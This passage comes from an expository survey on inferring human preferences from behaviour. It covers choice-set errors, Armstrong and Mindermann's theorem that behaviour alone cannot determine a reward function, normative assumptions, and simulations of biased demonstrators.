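Later researchers studied mistakes about the available actions in more detail. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

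The error enters through a part of the noisy-rational formula that the proportional sign usually hides. Written out in full, the probability of choosing option c from a set C is:

P(c | R, C) = exp(βR(c)) / Σ exp(βR(c′))

The sum in the denominator includes every option c′ in C, so adding an option the person never considered changes the preferences inferred from their choice.

Freedman and colleagues tested different errors about a person's options in four simulated grids containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the person's reward function while assuming the person had chosen from a different set. The researchers ran 24 trials for each kind of error and measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.

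| Could the person choose the best route? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person did not have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The worst error was to add a better route that the person could not choose while leaving out some routes that they could. In one trial it led to a regret of 24.7. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the high average came from a few trials with very high regret.

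Those disasters occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. Suppose a shop stocks only two packs of peanuts, both overpriced, and a shopper takes the cheaper one. If the robot's set omits the more expensive pack and includes a bargain that wasn't on the shelf, the robot will infer that the shopper wanted to pay more. If the set includes all three packs, the robot at least has evidence that the shopper turned down the highest price. In the grids, a person who chose the route with less lava from two bad routes could appear to be seeking out lava.

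Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards assuming a larger set of options. This would not help in their own peanut example, because the shopper noticed only one pack, and adding the cheaper one is enough to make the purchase look like the worst available choice. The suggestion is also based mainly on randomly generated sets in toy grids, which they acknowledge are unrealistic. When they simulated a more natural bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, adding a single route to the robot's set led to a regret of 0.67.

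A robot can detect some of these errors. If the person does something outside the set of options the robot assumed they had, that set must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on some safe behaviour. The robot can't detect its error from the peanut purchase, because its assumed set included the expensive pack.

Economists face the same problem with real shoppers. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), the most common approach is to assume, often without saying so, that people considered every feasible option or some known subset. In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019), this assumption changed the estimates of what shares five brands would have if every shopper considered all of them. In one market, General Mills led Kellogg by 31.6% to 28.3% when the analysis treated the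 shoppers' options as known, but Kellogg led by 34.6% to 33.4% when the analysis allowed for unobserved options.

Changes in prices or other features can provide some evidence about what people considered. If shoppers compare all the options, a small rise in the price of A should affect sales of B as much as the same rise in the price of B affects sales of A. *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021) uses departures from this symmetry to estimate how often people considered each option, and validates the method in a laboratory experiment where the true frequencies were known. The method still relies on a model of how attention works. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when people attend more closely to some comparisons than to others, fitting the standard noisy-rational model can produce the reverse of their true ranking of the options.

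### Ninety-nine dull days

Long-term plans show most clearly that a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but only if the rest of it is accurate. If it wrongly predicts that the person will take two days off, it scores 98%, and a training process that selects for accuracy will select the first model, which is wrong about what the person wants.

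The mistake becomes visible when circumstances change. If the person finds a shortcut to the goal, they will probably take it, but the model that attributes their work to enjoyment predicts that they will carry on as before.

Records of behaviour often leave out the information that would reveal a person's goal. Many data sets contain short snapshots of many people, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one. Longer records also have gaps. An internet company may know that a student read course notes on most days, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship.

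One objection is that real behaviour contains much more detail than "worked" or "did not work". Someone studying for an exam will practise past questions and skip chapters that are not on the syllabus, which a person reading for pleasure has little reason to do. A model that correctly represents the person's goal could predict these details and should score better on a finer measure, such as the log score, which is higher when the model gave more probability to what happened.

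Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable but answer it with an example from language modelling. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, with phrases nested inside other phrases. Yet at the time they wrote, models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence had better log scores for predicting the next word than models built around such trees. The tree structure seemed to matter mainly in rare sentences with long or nested dependencies, so getting it right added little to the average score. A person's goals might likewise affect only a small share of their daily actions.

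The analogy shows that a model with a more realistic structure can predict less accurately than a less realistic one, but it doesn't show that this will happen when systems learn about people. A model without built-in trees may also still learn some grammar. Later large language models have no built-in trees either, and how well they predict human choices is a separate question.

One remedy is to give more weight to the predictions that depend most on a person's goals, such as what they do when a short cut appears. More generally, Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many hypothetical situations as well as the one that produced the data. To predict well, the model would then have to correctly infer any preference that would change behaviour in one of those situations. But Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since most of these situations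 never occur.

Even passing that test might not be enough. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or convinced that he would relapse whatever he did. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, but Steinhardt and Evans think that he may not value it, and that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. They base this on what people know about addiction, and they doubt anyone could easily write that knowledge down as formal assumptions.

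They mention that wants could be reconnected to behaviour by predicting what Bob would choose after long thought, expert advice or a trial period without cigarettes. This treats some of his choices as better evidence than others, so someone has to decide how much thought is enough and which experts he should hear from.

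## Complete knowledge of behaviour does not determine preferences

Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not determine their preferences, though it would help in the examples so far, where the observer saw only part of what people would do. A system that knew what the canteen customer would order from every possible menu could see how far the orders depend on where each dish appears. With an equally complete record for Bob, the long-term smoker, it could look up what he would choose after a year of reflection.

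Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed a problem in which a system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes all the practical difficulties of collecting and processing data, but he still considered it wide open.

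### Why prediction leads only to imitation

Christiano's table is a complete policy, so a system that follows it will do exactly what the person would do, including overlooking the dish on the back of the menu and leaving the paper until the ninth day. To do better than the person, the system has to depart from the table somewhere, but the table doesn't show which entries are mistakes.

Better predictions of a person's behaviour can't show which parts of it are mistakes and which reflect preferences. Two models may predict equally well when Alice will finish her paper, but one attributes her delay to impatience and the other to a liking for last-minute work. An assistant would send her a reminder only if it used the first model. The model of a person's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair", determines which parts of their behaviour the assistant should improve on and which it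 should keep.

A crude model of human error is good enough for some tasks. People driving from one place to another mostly know what they are doing, so a system can treat their errors as noise. Christiano doubts that this will work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences and people's errors are less simple. A full account of how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals might be as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. It would also be harder to learn from data, because a learning system needs a measure of success and predictive accuracy is the wrong one.

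### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Christiano presented the problem as unsolved. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that knowledge of behaviour alone is not enough to solve it.

The planner p maps the reward function R to the policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely and knows how the environment works, so watching the person any longer would reveal nothing new. The task is to infer p and R from π, but any pair for which p(R) = π is compatible with the person's behaviour.

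Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

This planner is absurd because it ignores what the person wants, but the observer's data don't rule it out. To reject it, the observer needs an assumption about how people's wants affect their actions, and the theorem shows that this assumption cannot be inferred from the policy.

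The second part of the theorem is that, for any planner able to produce π, there is a reward function that makes it do so. An observer who assumes the wrong planner may therefore find a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, and have no sign that the assumption is wrong.

Ng and Russell had already found that many reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour, but that ambiguity is milder than the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Some of it is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change the person's preferences. An observer can remove much of the rest by watching an optimal person in many different environments. Watching more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity in the theorem, because the policy already covers every situation the person could face.

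In terms of Bayes' rule, the missing piece is a prior over planners. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), this has no value. Evans and colleagues could calculate something similar for their diners because they allowed only six planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the gap to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

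### Three explanations of a cup of tea

Suppose an office worker buys either tea or coffee each morning. Her whole policy is to buy the tea unless it costs over £3 more than the coffee.

| Planner | What she wants | What an assistant would buy her |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: always takes the best option | Tea, by a margin worth £3, and to keep her money | Tea, unless it costs over £3 more |
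| Anti-rational: always takes the worst option | Coffee, by a margin worth £3, and to lose her money | Coffee, at the highest price it can find |
| Indifferent: follows the rule whatever she wants | Nothing in particular | Anything |

The second row reverses both the planner and the reward function of the first, and the two reversals cancel out. Suppose tea costs £2 more than coffee. The rational worker takes the tea because it is worth £3 more to her. The anti-rational worker dislikes tea by the same £3 but enjoys losing the extra £2, so the tea is £1 worse for her than the coffee, and she takes it because she always picks the worst option. The two make the same choice at every price, so no experiment with prices can tell them apart. The indifferent planner also fits the worker's behaviour, and it would fit equally well if she secretly wanted coffee.

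The fully rational explanation looks right here because buying tea is hardly a mistake. It looks much worse when people do make mistakes, because it interprets every mistake as a preference. It would imply that the canteen customer prefers dishes listed at the top of menus and that the writer enjoys working on the last possible day.

### At least half of the worst possible regret

Armstrong and Mindermann show that no policy lets an assistant do tolerably well whatever the person wants. They use a result by Everitt and colleagues, who had studied systems that receive a corrupted version of their reward. The result is that for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret (here, its shortfall from the best possible reward) is at least half of the largest regret possible.

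The reason is that every reward function R has an opposite, −R. Let M be the largest regret any policy can have under any reward function, and choose an R under which some policy has that regret. The best policy for R then earns M more than the worst. Suppose the assistant's policy earns x more than the worst one. If the person wants R, the assistant's regret is M − x. If the person wants −R, the best and worst policies change places, and its regret is x. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more. By the first theorem, the person's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R.

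Suppose the assistant has to buy the office worker one of two drinks. The one she wants is worth 1 to her and the other −1, so buying the wrong one has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an average regret of 1 whichever she wants, half the maximum. Even after watching her buy tea for years, the assistant could not guarantee a lower average regret.

This result is about the worst case and does not imply that an assistant will usually do so badly. If the assistant has some reason to think that R is more likely than −R, it can do better on average by acting on that reason. The theorem means only that the reason has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour.

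### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor does not rule out a planner that ignores rewards, even though such a planner seems contrived. Many other impossibility results in machine learning matter less once the learner prefers simple explanations. For instance, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but a learner that favours smooth ones will often predict the next point well.

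They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Since anyone with a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some very odd pairs are almost as simple as the policy:

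- a planner that follows π whatever the reward function, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π would do and 0 for anything else
- the previous pair with both the planner and the reward function reversed

Each of these needs only a program for π and a few fixed instructions, so they are all among the simplest compatible pairs.

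The reversal also works when R captures what a person really wants and p captures how they go wrong. The pair −p and −R predicts the same behaviour, and the extra minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot reliably distinguish what people want from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair is much more complex than the odd ones. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's initial probability. If the sensible pair were 30 bits longer than an odd one, it would start out about a billion times less likely, and no observation would change that ratio because both pairs make the same predictions.

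They support this last claim with arguments but do not prove it. One argument is that a sensible pair has to include the size of each bias. For example, anchoring leads people to offer more for goods after seeing a high but irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about which choices are irrational. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave participants a well-known puzzle about gambles. The participants disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If a sensible pair depends on judgements like these, it contains information that is not in the policy.

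Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. A penalty for slow programs would not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three odd pairs, but not necessarily a combination that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, however, and the sensible pair could be the shortest program in a language designed for that purpose. In a note introducing Armstrong's post on the theorem, Rohin Shah points out that the proof does not clearly extend to the simplicity penalties used in machine learning, although Shah finds it suggestive.

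### The comparison with physics

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that if this argument shows that Occam's razor can't find people's preferences, it should also show that it can't find the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions, much as we might explain behaviour by applying a planner to a reward function. But the same history also fits odd explanations. The universe might have begun empty, with a single law that lists everything that will ever happen, or the initial conditions might contain the whole of history, with laws that do nothing. Both explanations can use the shortest description of the history, so both are close to the simplest possible.

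Kokotajlo also identified a gap in the case for the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is complex, but they need to show that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy. The sensible pair might itself be that program, because simulating someone's real planner pursuing their real wants may be the shortest way to calculate what they will do. The odd pairs all include a program for the policy, so they would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer.

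Armstrong replied that the sensible pair can produce a measure of how far each action falls short of what the person wants, which the policy alone cannot. A program that generates both the policy and this measure should be longer than one that generates only the policy, unless there is a simple way to derive the measure from the policy, and nobody has found one. This gives a reason to doubt the possibility Kokotajlo raised but does not rule it out. Kokotajlo thought the reply assumed what it had to show.

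The reversed pair is a more serious problem than the odd ones. Even if the shortest program did contain a person's real wants, changing a few signs would give the opposite wants, and a program can minimise a cost as easily as maximise a reward. Kokotajlo replied that physical theories must also have reversed versions, and physicists manage. But either version works for predicting the future, whereas an assistant has to act on the reward function itself.

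Physicists can also set up many different initial conditions and watch the same laws act on each. An observer of a person sees only one planner working on one reward function, and can't replace either to see what changes.

Kokotajlo's objection weakens the conjecture but does not affect the first theorem. Kokotajlo still suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly because the simplest account of a human brain may have many components, with no obvious division between planner and reward.

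### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Some of the odd explanations look easy to dismiss. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader described picking up a knife and making a sandwich. The reader could have used the knife on themselves, and an anti-rational account implies that they wanted to. The reader thought this one choice was enough to reject that account, and that a few similar, obvious constraints might rule out the others.

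Armstrong agreed that any particular account is easy to exclude, but replied that a huge number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Adding constraints until only the right one was left would amount to writing out the reward function by hand. The reader then suggested scoring each pair on how well it predicts behaviour and on how much reward its reward function assigns to what people do. This would exclude the anti-rational pair, but it would also favour reward functions that assign high reward to people's habitual mistakes.

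The knife example is convincing because everyone already assumes that people don't want to be stabbed. In *Normative assumptions*, a post on regret, Armstrong calls this sort of premise a normative assumption, meaning one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. No observation can count for or against such an assumption, so it is part of the definition of what the person wants.

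One assumption that might help determine preferences is that people's expressions of regret are sincere. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. They might like swords, or they might just like saying those words on those occasions. If their regret is sincere, they want the sword. But this still doesn't show that they are rational, because they could be an anti-rational person who wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails to.

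Once an assumption has connected some of the behaviour to the person's wants, observing more behaviour helps, because simplicity can then help to choose between accounts. If the person can also influence which gift they get, and repeatedly tries for the sword, the anti-rational account needs a reason why they succeed at one thing and fail at the other. That makes it more complicated than an account in which they want the sword and say so.

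But the assumption is not always right. Someone may pretend to like a present because a beloved relative gave it to them, and a commenter imagined a person who regrets every choice they make. Each exception has to be described separately, and a long list of exceptions makes it hard again to tell complicated preferences from complicated mistakes.

Another candidate assumption is that certain differences between situations shouldn't matter. In *Normative assumptions*, a post on answers, emotions and narratives, Armstrong imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, shoppers hear a random number before they make an offer. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them, and in the third, the exchange is also broadcast to the world. The shoppers' offers might shift by the same amount in all three. Armstrong would call the shift a bias in the first version, perfectly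 rational in the third, and somewhere in between in the second. The judgements differ, though the behaviour is the same, because most people think that dignity matters and random numbers don't.

Economists also depend on normative assumptions, even when they treat people as perfectly rational. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) gives the example of someone who prefers cake to a painful death when they have the choice, but prefers death to cake when someone else imposes the outcome. Choices reveal only what a person wants when choosing, so they can never reveal the second preference. No data exclude this possibility, and economists ignore it because it is ridiculous.

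Köszegi and Rabin recommend making the assumptions explicit and keeping them as mild as possible. In one of their examples, a person sees a fair coin land heads six times and then bets on the next flip. A correct bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45, and a correct bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55. If the person bets on tails and doesn't care about coin flips for their own sake, they must believe that tails is more likely, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

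An observer who has identified the mistake can use it to learn what the person wants. Suppose that after six heads, the person chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, they choose blueberries for heads and huckleberries for tails. If they believe that the other side of the coin is due, they must like blueberries more. An observer who instead explained the bets by a taste for betting on change would not learn which berry the person prefers.

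An observer can learn more about preferences by making stronger assumptions about behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, it can identify the learner's favourite action in each state, but it cannot in general learn anything about how the learner ranks the others. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can put a limit on the error in its estimate of the whole reward function, and that limit depends on how often the learner visits each state. This stronger assumption is probably false of people, since a perfectly noisy-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action.

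### Where the assumptions could come from

Human agreement is one possible source of normative assumptions. People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and their judgements often match. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share some normative assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. The experiments on the tempted diners measured the results of such shared assumptions, though participants did not always agree on what they saw.

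Researchers can also ask people which principles they want to follow. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants in a laboratory experiment which standard axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that conflicted with the axioms they had picked. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit, which is good evidence that they regarded the original choices as mistakes. Using the revised choices to infer preferences still assumes that they are closer to what people want than the original ones, but people might have revised them to look consistent.

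Cognitive science may supply a more general restriction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that assuming people make good use of limited mental resources may be enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion, because planners such as the anti-rational one would then be implausible from the start.

A different approach is to study people whose goals the researcher already knows. If a volunteer has agreed to steer a robot arm to a red block, any detour is a mistake. Some researchers use such data to learn the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip that step and train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The network learns from examples of behaviour paired with rewards, so it needs no model of how people err. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from extremely poor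 demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

Training on examples with known rewards answers the theorem, because those rewards are information that the policy doesn't contain. But it works only if people behave the same way when the system is in use as they did in the training examples. A researcher can tell a volunteer which block to aim for, but can't decide how much someone should care about their career or health, and people may not make the same kinds of mistake about a career as about a block.

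A system might also look at how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a strong hand and calls against an opponent who is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he probably will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both fit the call. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether her decision depended on the cards or on the opponent's manner. In a computer program, the observer could check this by reading the code, but in a brain it would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents the opponent.

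### Simply asking people

A system may not avoid this problem by asking people what they want, even when their answers seem clear. For example, a person can say, "If I were more rational, I would be exercising now instead of watching television," which seems to settle what they want and which of their actions is the mistake.

A person's complete policy already includes their answers to every possible question, so the theorem covers answers as well as other behaviour. In the anti-rational account of the office worker, she says she likes tea because saying so is the worst action available. A more ordinary account is that people say whatever makes a good impression. To learn from an answer, a system needs a model of how answers depend on what people want, just as it does for purchases.

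Designers could train the system to recognise lies and self-deception from a set of labelled examples. But the labels are also things that people have said. *Normative assumptions* notes that if one group speaks and another labels, the system uses the second group's biases to judge the first group's. Armstrong thinks such a procedure would be somewhat useful as a definition of human values, but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

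Asking people what they want may still make the problem smaller. In a comment on *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. If their underlying wants are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. The comparison would show a system where to look for a bias, but not whether it affects what people do or what they say they approve of. A person who eats a doughnut and disapproves of doing so may have given in to temptation, or may enjoy doughnuts and have absorbed other people's disapproval.

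The post describes a hopeful and a pessimistic possibility. In the hopeful one, designers label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, which help the system interpret the enormous amount that people have written about one another. Once the system has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can read novels and psychology papers as information about what people want, and work out which statements are lies or exaggerations. This resembles Armstrong's broader research plan, in which people build in the assumptions and definitions and the AI does most of the inference (Future of Life Institute, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, 2019).

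The pessimistic possibility is that preferences and biases do not form separate groups. Anchoring bias may have more in common with a taste for certain foods than with racial bias or hindsight bias. A system that learned from a few examples would then make large errors on cases unlike them. Greater intelligence would not help, because even an ideal reasoner can't sort pictures into someone's intended categories if the labelled examples leave those categories ambiguous.

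Language models provide some evidence for the hopeful view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that models trained on human text can often use words such as "helpful" in the right contexts, which suggests that they have learned a good deal about the concepts people use to judge actions. A model that has learned these concepts has taken its normative assumptions from the people who wrote the text. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows that such assumptions must come from outside the behaviour they interpret, but not that they are hard to find.

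### When there may be no reward function to find

All of these replies assume that people have a reward function and try to identify it. Armstrong's post opens with a simple agent for which that assumption seems doubtful. The agent keeps pressing one of two buttons, and changes to the other whenever an outsider presses a separate switch. This is its entire program, so an observer who knows the program has nothing left to discover about the agent.

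The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the switch forces it to act against its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. It might want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from some constraint. Or the switch might change what it wants. Each description fits the program completely, and no further fact about the agent would make one of them correct.

People are more complicated, but the same question arises whenever something changes their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, watches them buy the product, and may then conclude that they like it. The complete policy includes what people do after being manipulated, so a system that assumes they are fully rational treats whatever they then choose as what they want.

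One of Armstrong's readers suggested that if pressing the switch reduced the evolutionary fitness of the agent with the buttons, the switch must have damaged it. Christiano had already considered a similar answer for people, and thought that the most likely principled account of what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success. But few people would want an assistant that tried to maximise their number of descendants.

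Christiano therefore expected that progress in cognitive science might show that the question was not well defined. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support this more specifically by arguing that people construct many of their preferences when they need them, out of reasons and values such as honesty or health. Sometimes these values do not produce a ranking. A person who must choose between severe poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may neither think that one is better nor think that they are equally good. A reward function can't represent this because it gives every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or tied.

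They propose a model in which a person first judges the options by each value separately, then combines the judgements as far as possible, and then decides. This is a richer account of wants, but the theorem still applies. An observer would have to decide whether a surprising choice came from an unusual value, an unusual way of combining values or a mistake in the final decision.

They also propose that AI assistants follow standards suited to their role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected, instead of trying to maximise the user's preferences. For some tasks this removes the need to infer a reward function. A waiter can mention a dish on the back of the menu and let the customer choose, without judging which dish the customer prefers. But a colleague who collects lunch for the customer during a meeting has to pick a dish, and so still needs some estimate of what the customer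 would like.

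## Simulated people with known biases: how much a wrong model costs

Researchers can measure the error in an inferred want only if they know what the person actually wants. They can't observe this directly in real people, and asking doesn't settle it because the answers need interpreting too. Real people also have several biases at once, and an experimenter can't assign them one at a time.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who each had a reward function and one bias. They generated behaviour from the two and measured how well a robot could infer the reward function. Such simulations can show how much a given bias affects the inference, both when the robot's model of the person includes that bias and when it doesn't. They can't show which biases real people have.

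### Changing one part of the Bellman equation

A perfect planner in an MDP follows the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation by looking one step ahead. The value of a situation is the value of the best action available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. In symbols:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

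Here P is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor. A computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess for every V and recalculating until the numbers stop changing.

Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of this equation and leaving the rest alone.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
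| Taking the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Noise |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Good outcomes get extra weight, or bad ones do | Optimism or pessimism |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Likely outcomes look more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
| Immediate reward | Losses loom larger than gains, and large amounts shrink | Loss aversion, as in prospect theory |
| Adding reward to future value | Only the most intense moment counts | Neglect of duration |
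| Discounting | Later rewards count for too little, or for nothing | Short-sightedness |

Short-sightedness came in three forms: a lower γ, a plan that stops after a fixed number of steps, and hyperbolic discounting.

Each bias has a number that sets its strength. For the illusion of control, the simulated person raises every probability to the power n and rescales the results to sum to 1. If an action has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of failing, a person with n = 3 treats the 80% as 98%. A person with n = 0.1 treats it as 53%, and so underestimates their control.

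### Worse than not inferring at all

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated problems. Each had 10 states and 2 actions, and each action could lead to either of two states. Three states carried rewards, each of which could take one of four sizes, so there were 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The robot watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so its errors came from its model of the person rather than from approximations in the calculation.

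Chan and colleagues scored the robot by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reward function. A robot that assigns all its probability to the true reward function scores 0. One that spreads its probability evenly over all 64 candidates scores ln 64, or 4.16, and one that assigns high probability to a wrong candidate can score far worse.

Some robots had a correct model of the person's bias, while others assumed noisy rationality with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed inference much more than any difference between the biases did. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

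The canteen example shows how evidence can make an inference worse. Suppose the customer prefers B but overlooks it on 70% of days. A system that gives each dish a 50% chance of being the customer's favourite has a log loss of 0.69. After ten orders, a system that assumes the customer always sees both dishes favours A by 4,096 to 1, for a log loss of 8.3. A system that allows for the oversight has a log loss of about 0.29 on the same orders.

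In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a person on a small grid plans only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because the better one is farther away than that. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational takes this as evidence that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

Overconfidence causes part of the damage. A lower β would reduce that overconfidence but would also limit what the robot can learn. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on simulated grids, where assuming an expert slightly less reliable than the real one worked better than assuming a more reliable one, particularly when data were scarce.

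### What a short-sighted driver reveals

When the robot knew the bias, every type except loss aversion had at least one strength at which 30 steps of biased behaviour revealed more than 30 steps of perfect behaviour. Chan and colleagues had expected perfect planners to be the easiest people to learn from. Strong optimism was the most informative setting, followed by the "illusion of control" with n = 0.1, which at that value means an exaggerated sense of helplessness, and then noise with β = 10.

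In a driving simulation, a driver wants to merge into a lane where two cars are travelling below the driver's target speed. The robot considers four reward functions, which differ only in how much the driver cares about keeping to that speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the robot is given this number.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward function |
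|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who plans 7 steps ahead reveals almost nothing about which of the four reward functions it has, so the robot's log loss stays close to the ln 4, or 1.386, that guessing would give. That driver merges between the two cars under all four reward functions, so seeing the merge doesn't favour any of them. The drivers with shorter plans also merge if they care little about speed, but if they care a lot, they leave the road by mistake while overtaking the car in front, which lets the robot infer how much they care.

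A second inference method, which looks for a single best estimate, gave a similar result. The similarity between the true and inferred reward weights, where 1 means they point in the same direction, was 0.999 for the driver who planned 3 steps ahead and 0.350 for the one who planned 7. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers started the search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck elsewhere.

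The robot could still copy the far-sighted driver's manoeuvre in the same traffic, but in different traffic the best action might depend on how much the driver values speed.

Chan and colleagues also prove that perfect behaviour sometimes carries no information. Suppose one option is worth 1, 2, 3 or more to a person and the other is worth 0. A perfect chooser takes the first option every time, whatever its value. A noisy chooser with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3, so the robot can infer the value from the frequency. The proof assumes that the robot knows these frequencies exactly. In practice, telling a value of 9 from a value of 10 would take tens of thousands of choices, because the person would take the other option only about once in 8,000 choices if the value were 9 and once in 22,000 if it were 10.

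The result also gives no reason to expect real people's biases to help, because the comparison used each bias at its most informative strength and many other settings made inference harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which in the merging task would mean driving off the road during the demonstration.

### The right bias at the wrong strength

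A robot will rarely know exactly how biased someone is, so Chan and colleagues tested a robot whose model of the person had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases it still did much better than a robot that assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, for instance by assuming that a person who planned a fixed number of steps ahead steeply discounted future rewards. But the robot needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a perfect planner.

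Knowing the type of bias is enough for the diner who gave in to temptation, because Alice prefers the café for every k above 0. For the canteen customer, the strength of the bias also matters, because the inferred preference changes from A to B when the chance of overlooking B passes 60%. An approximate model is safest when the inferred preference stays the same across all plausible strengths of the bias, which a designer can check before relying on the model.

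### How fast the error grows

Simulations cover only the biases that researchers think of. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a general relationship between error in a model of behaviour and error in the reward function inferred with it.

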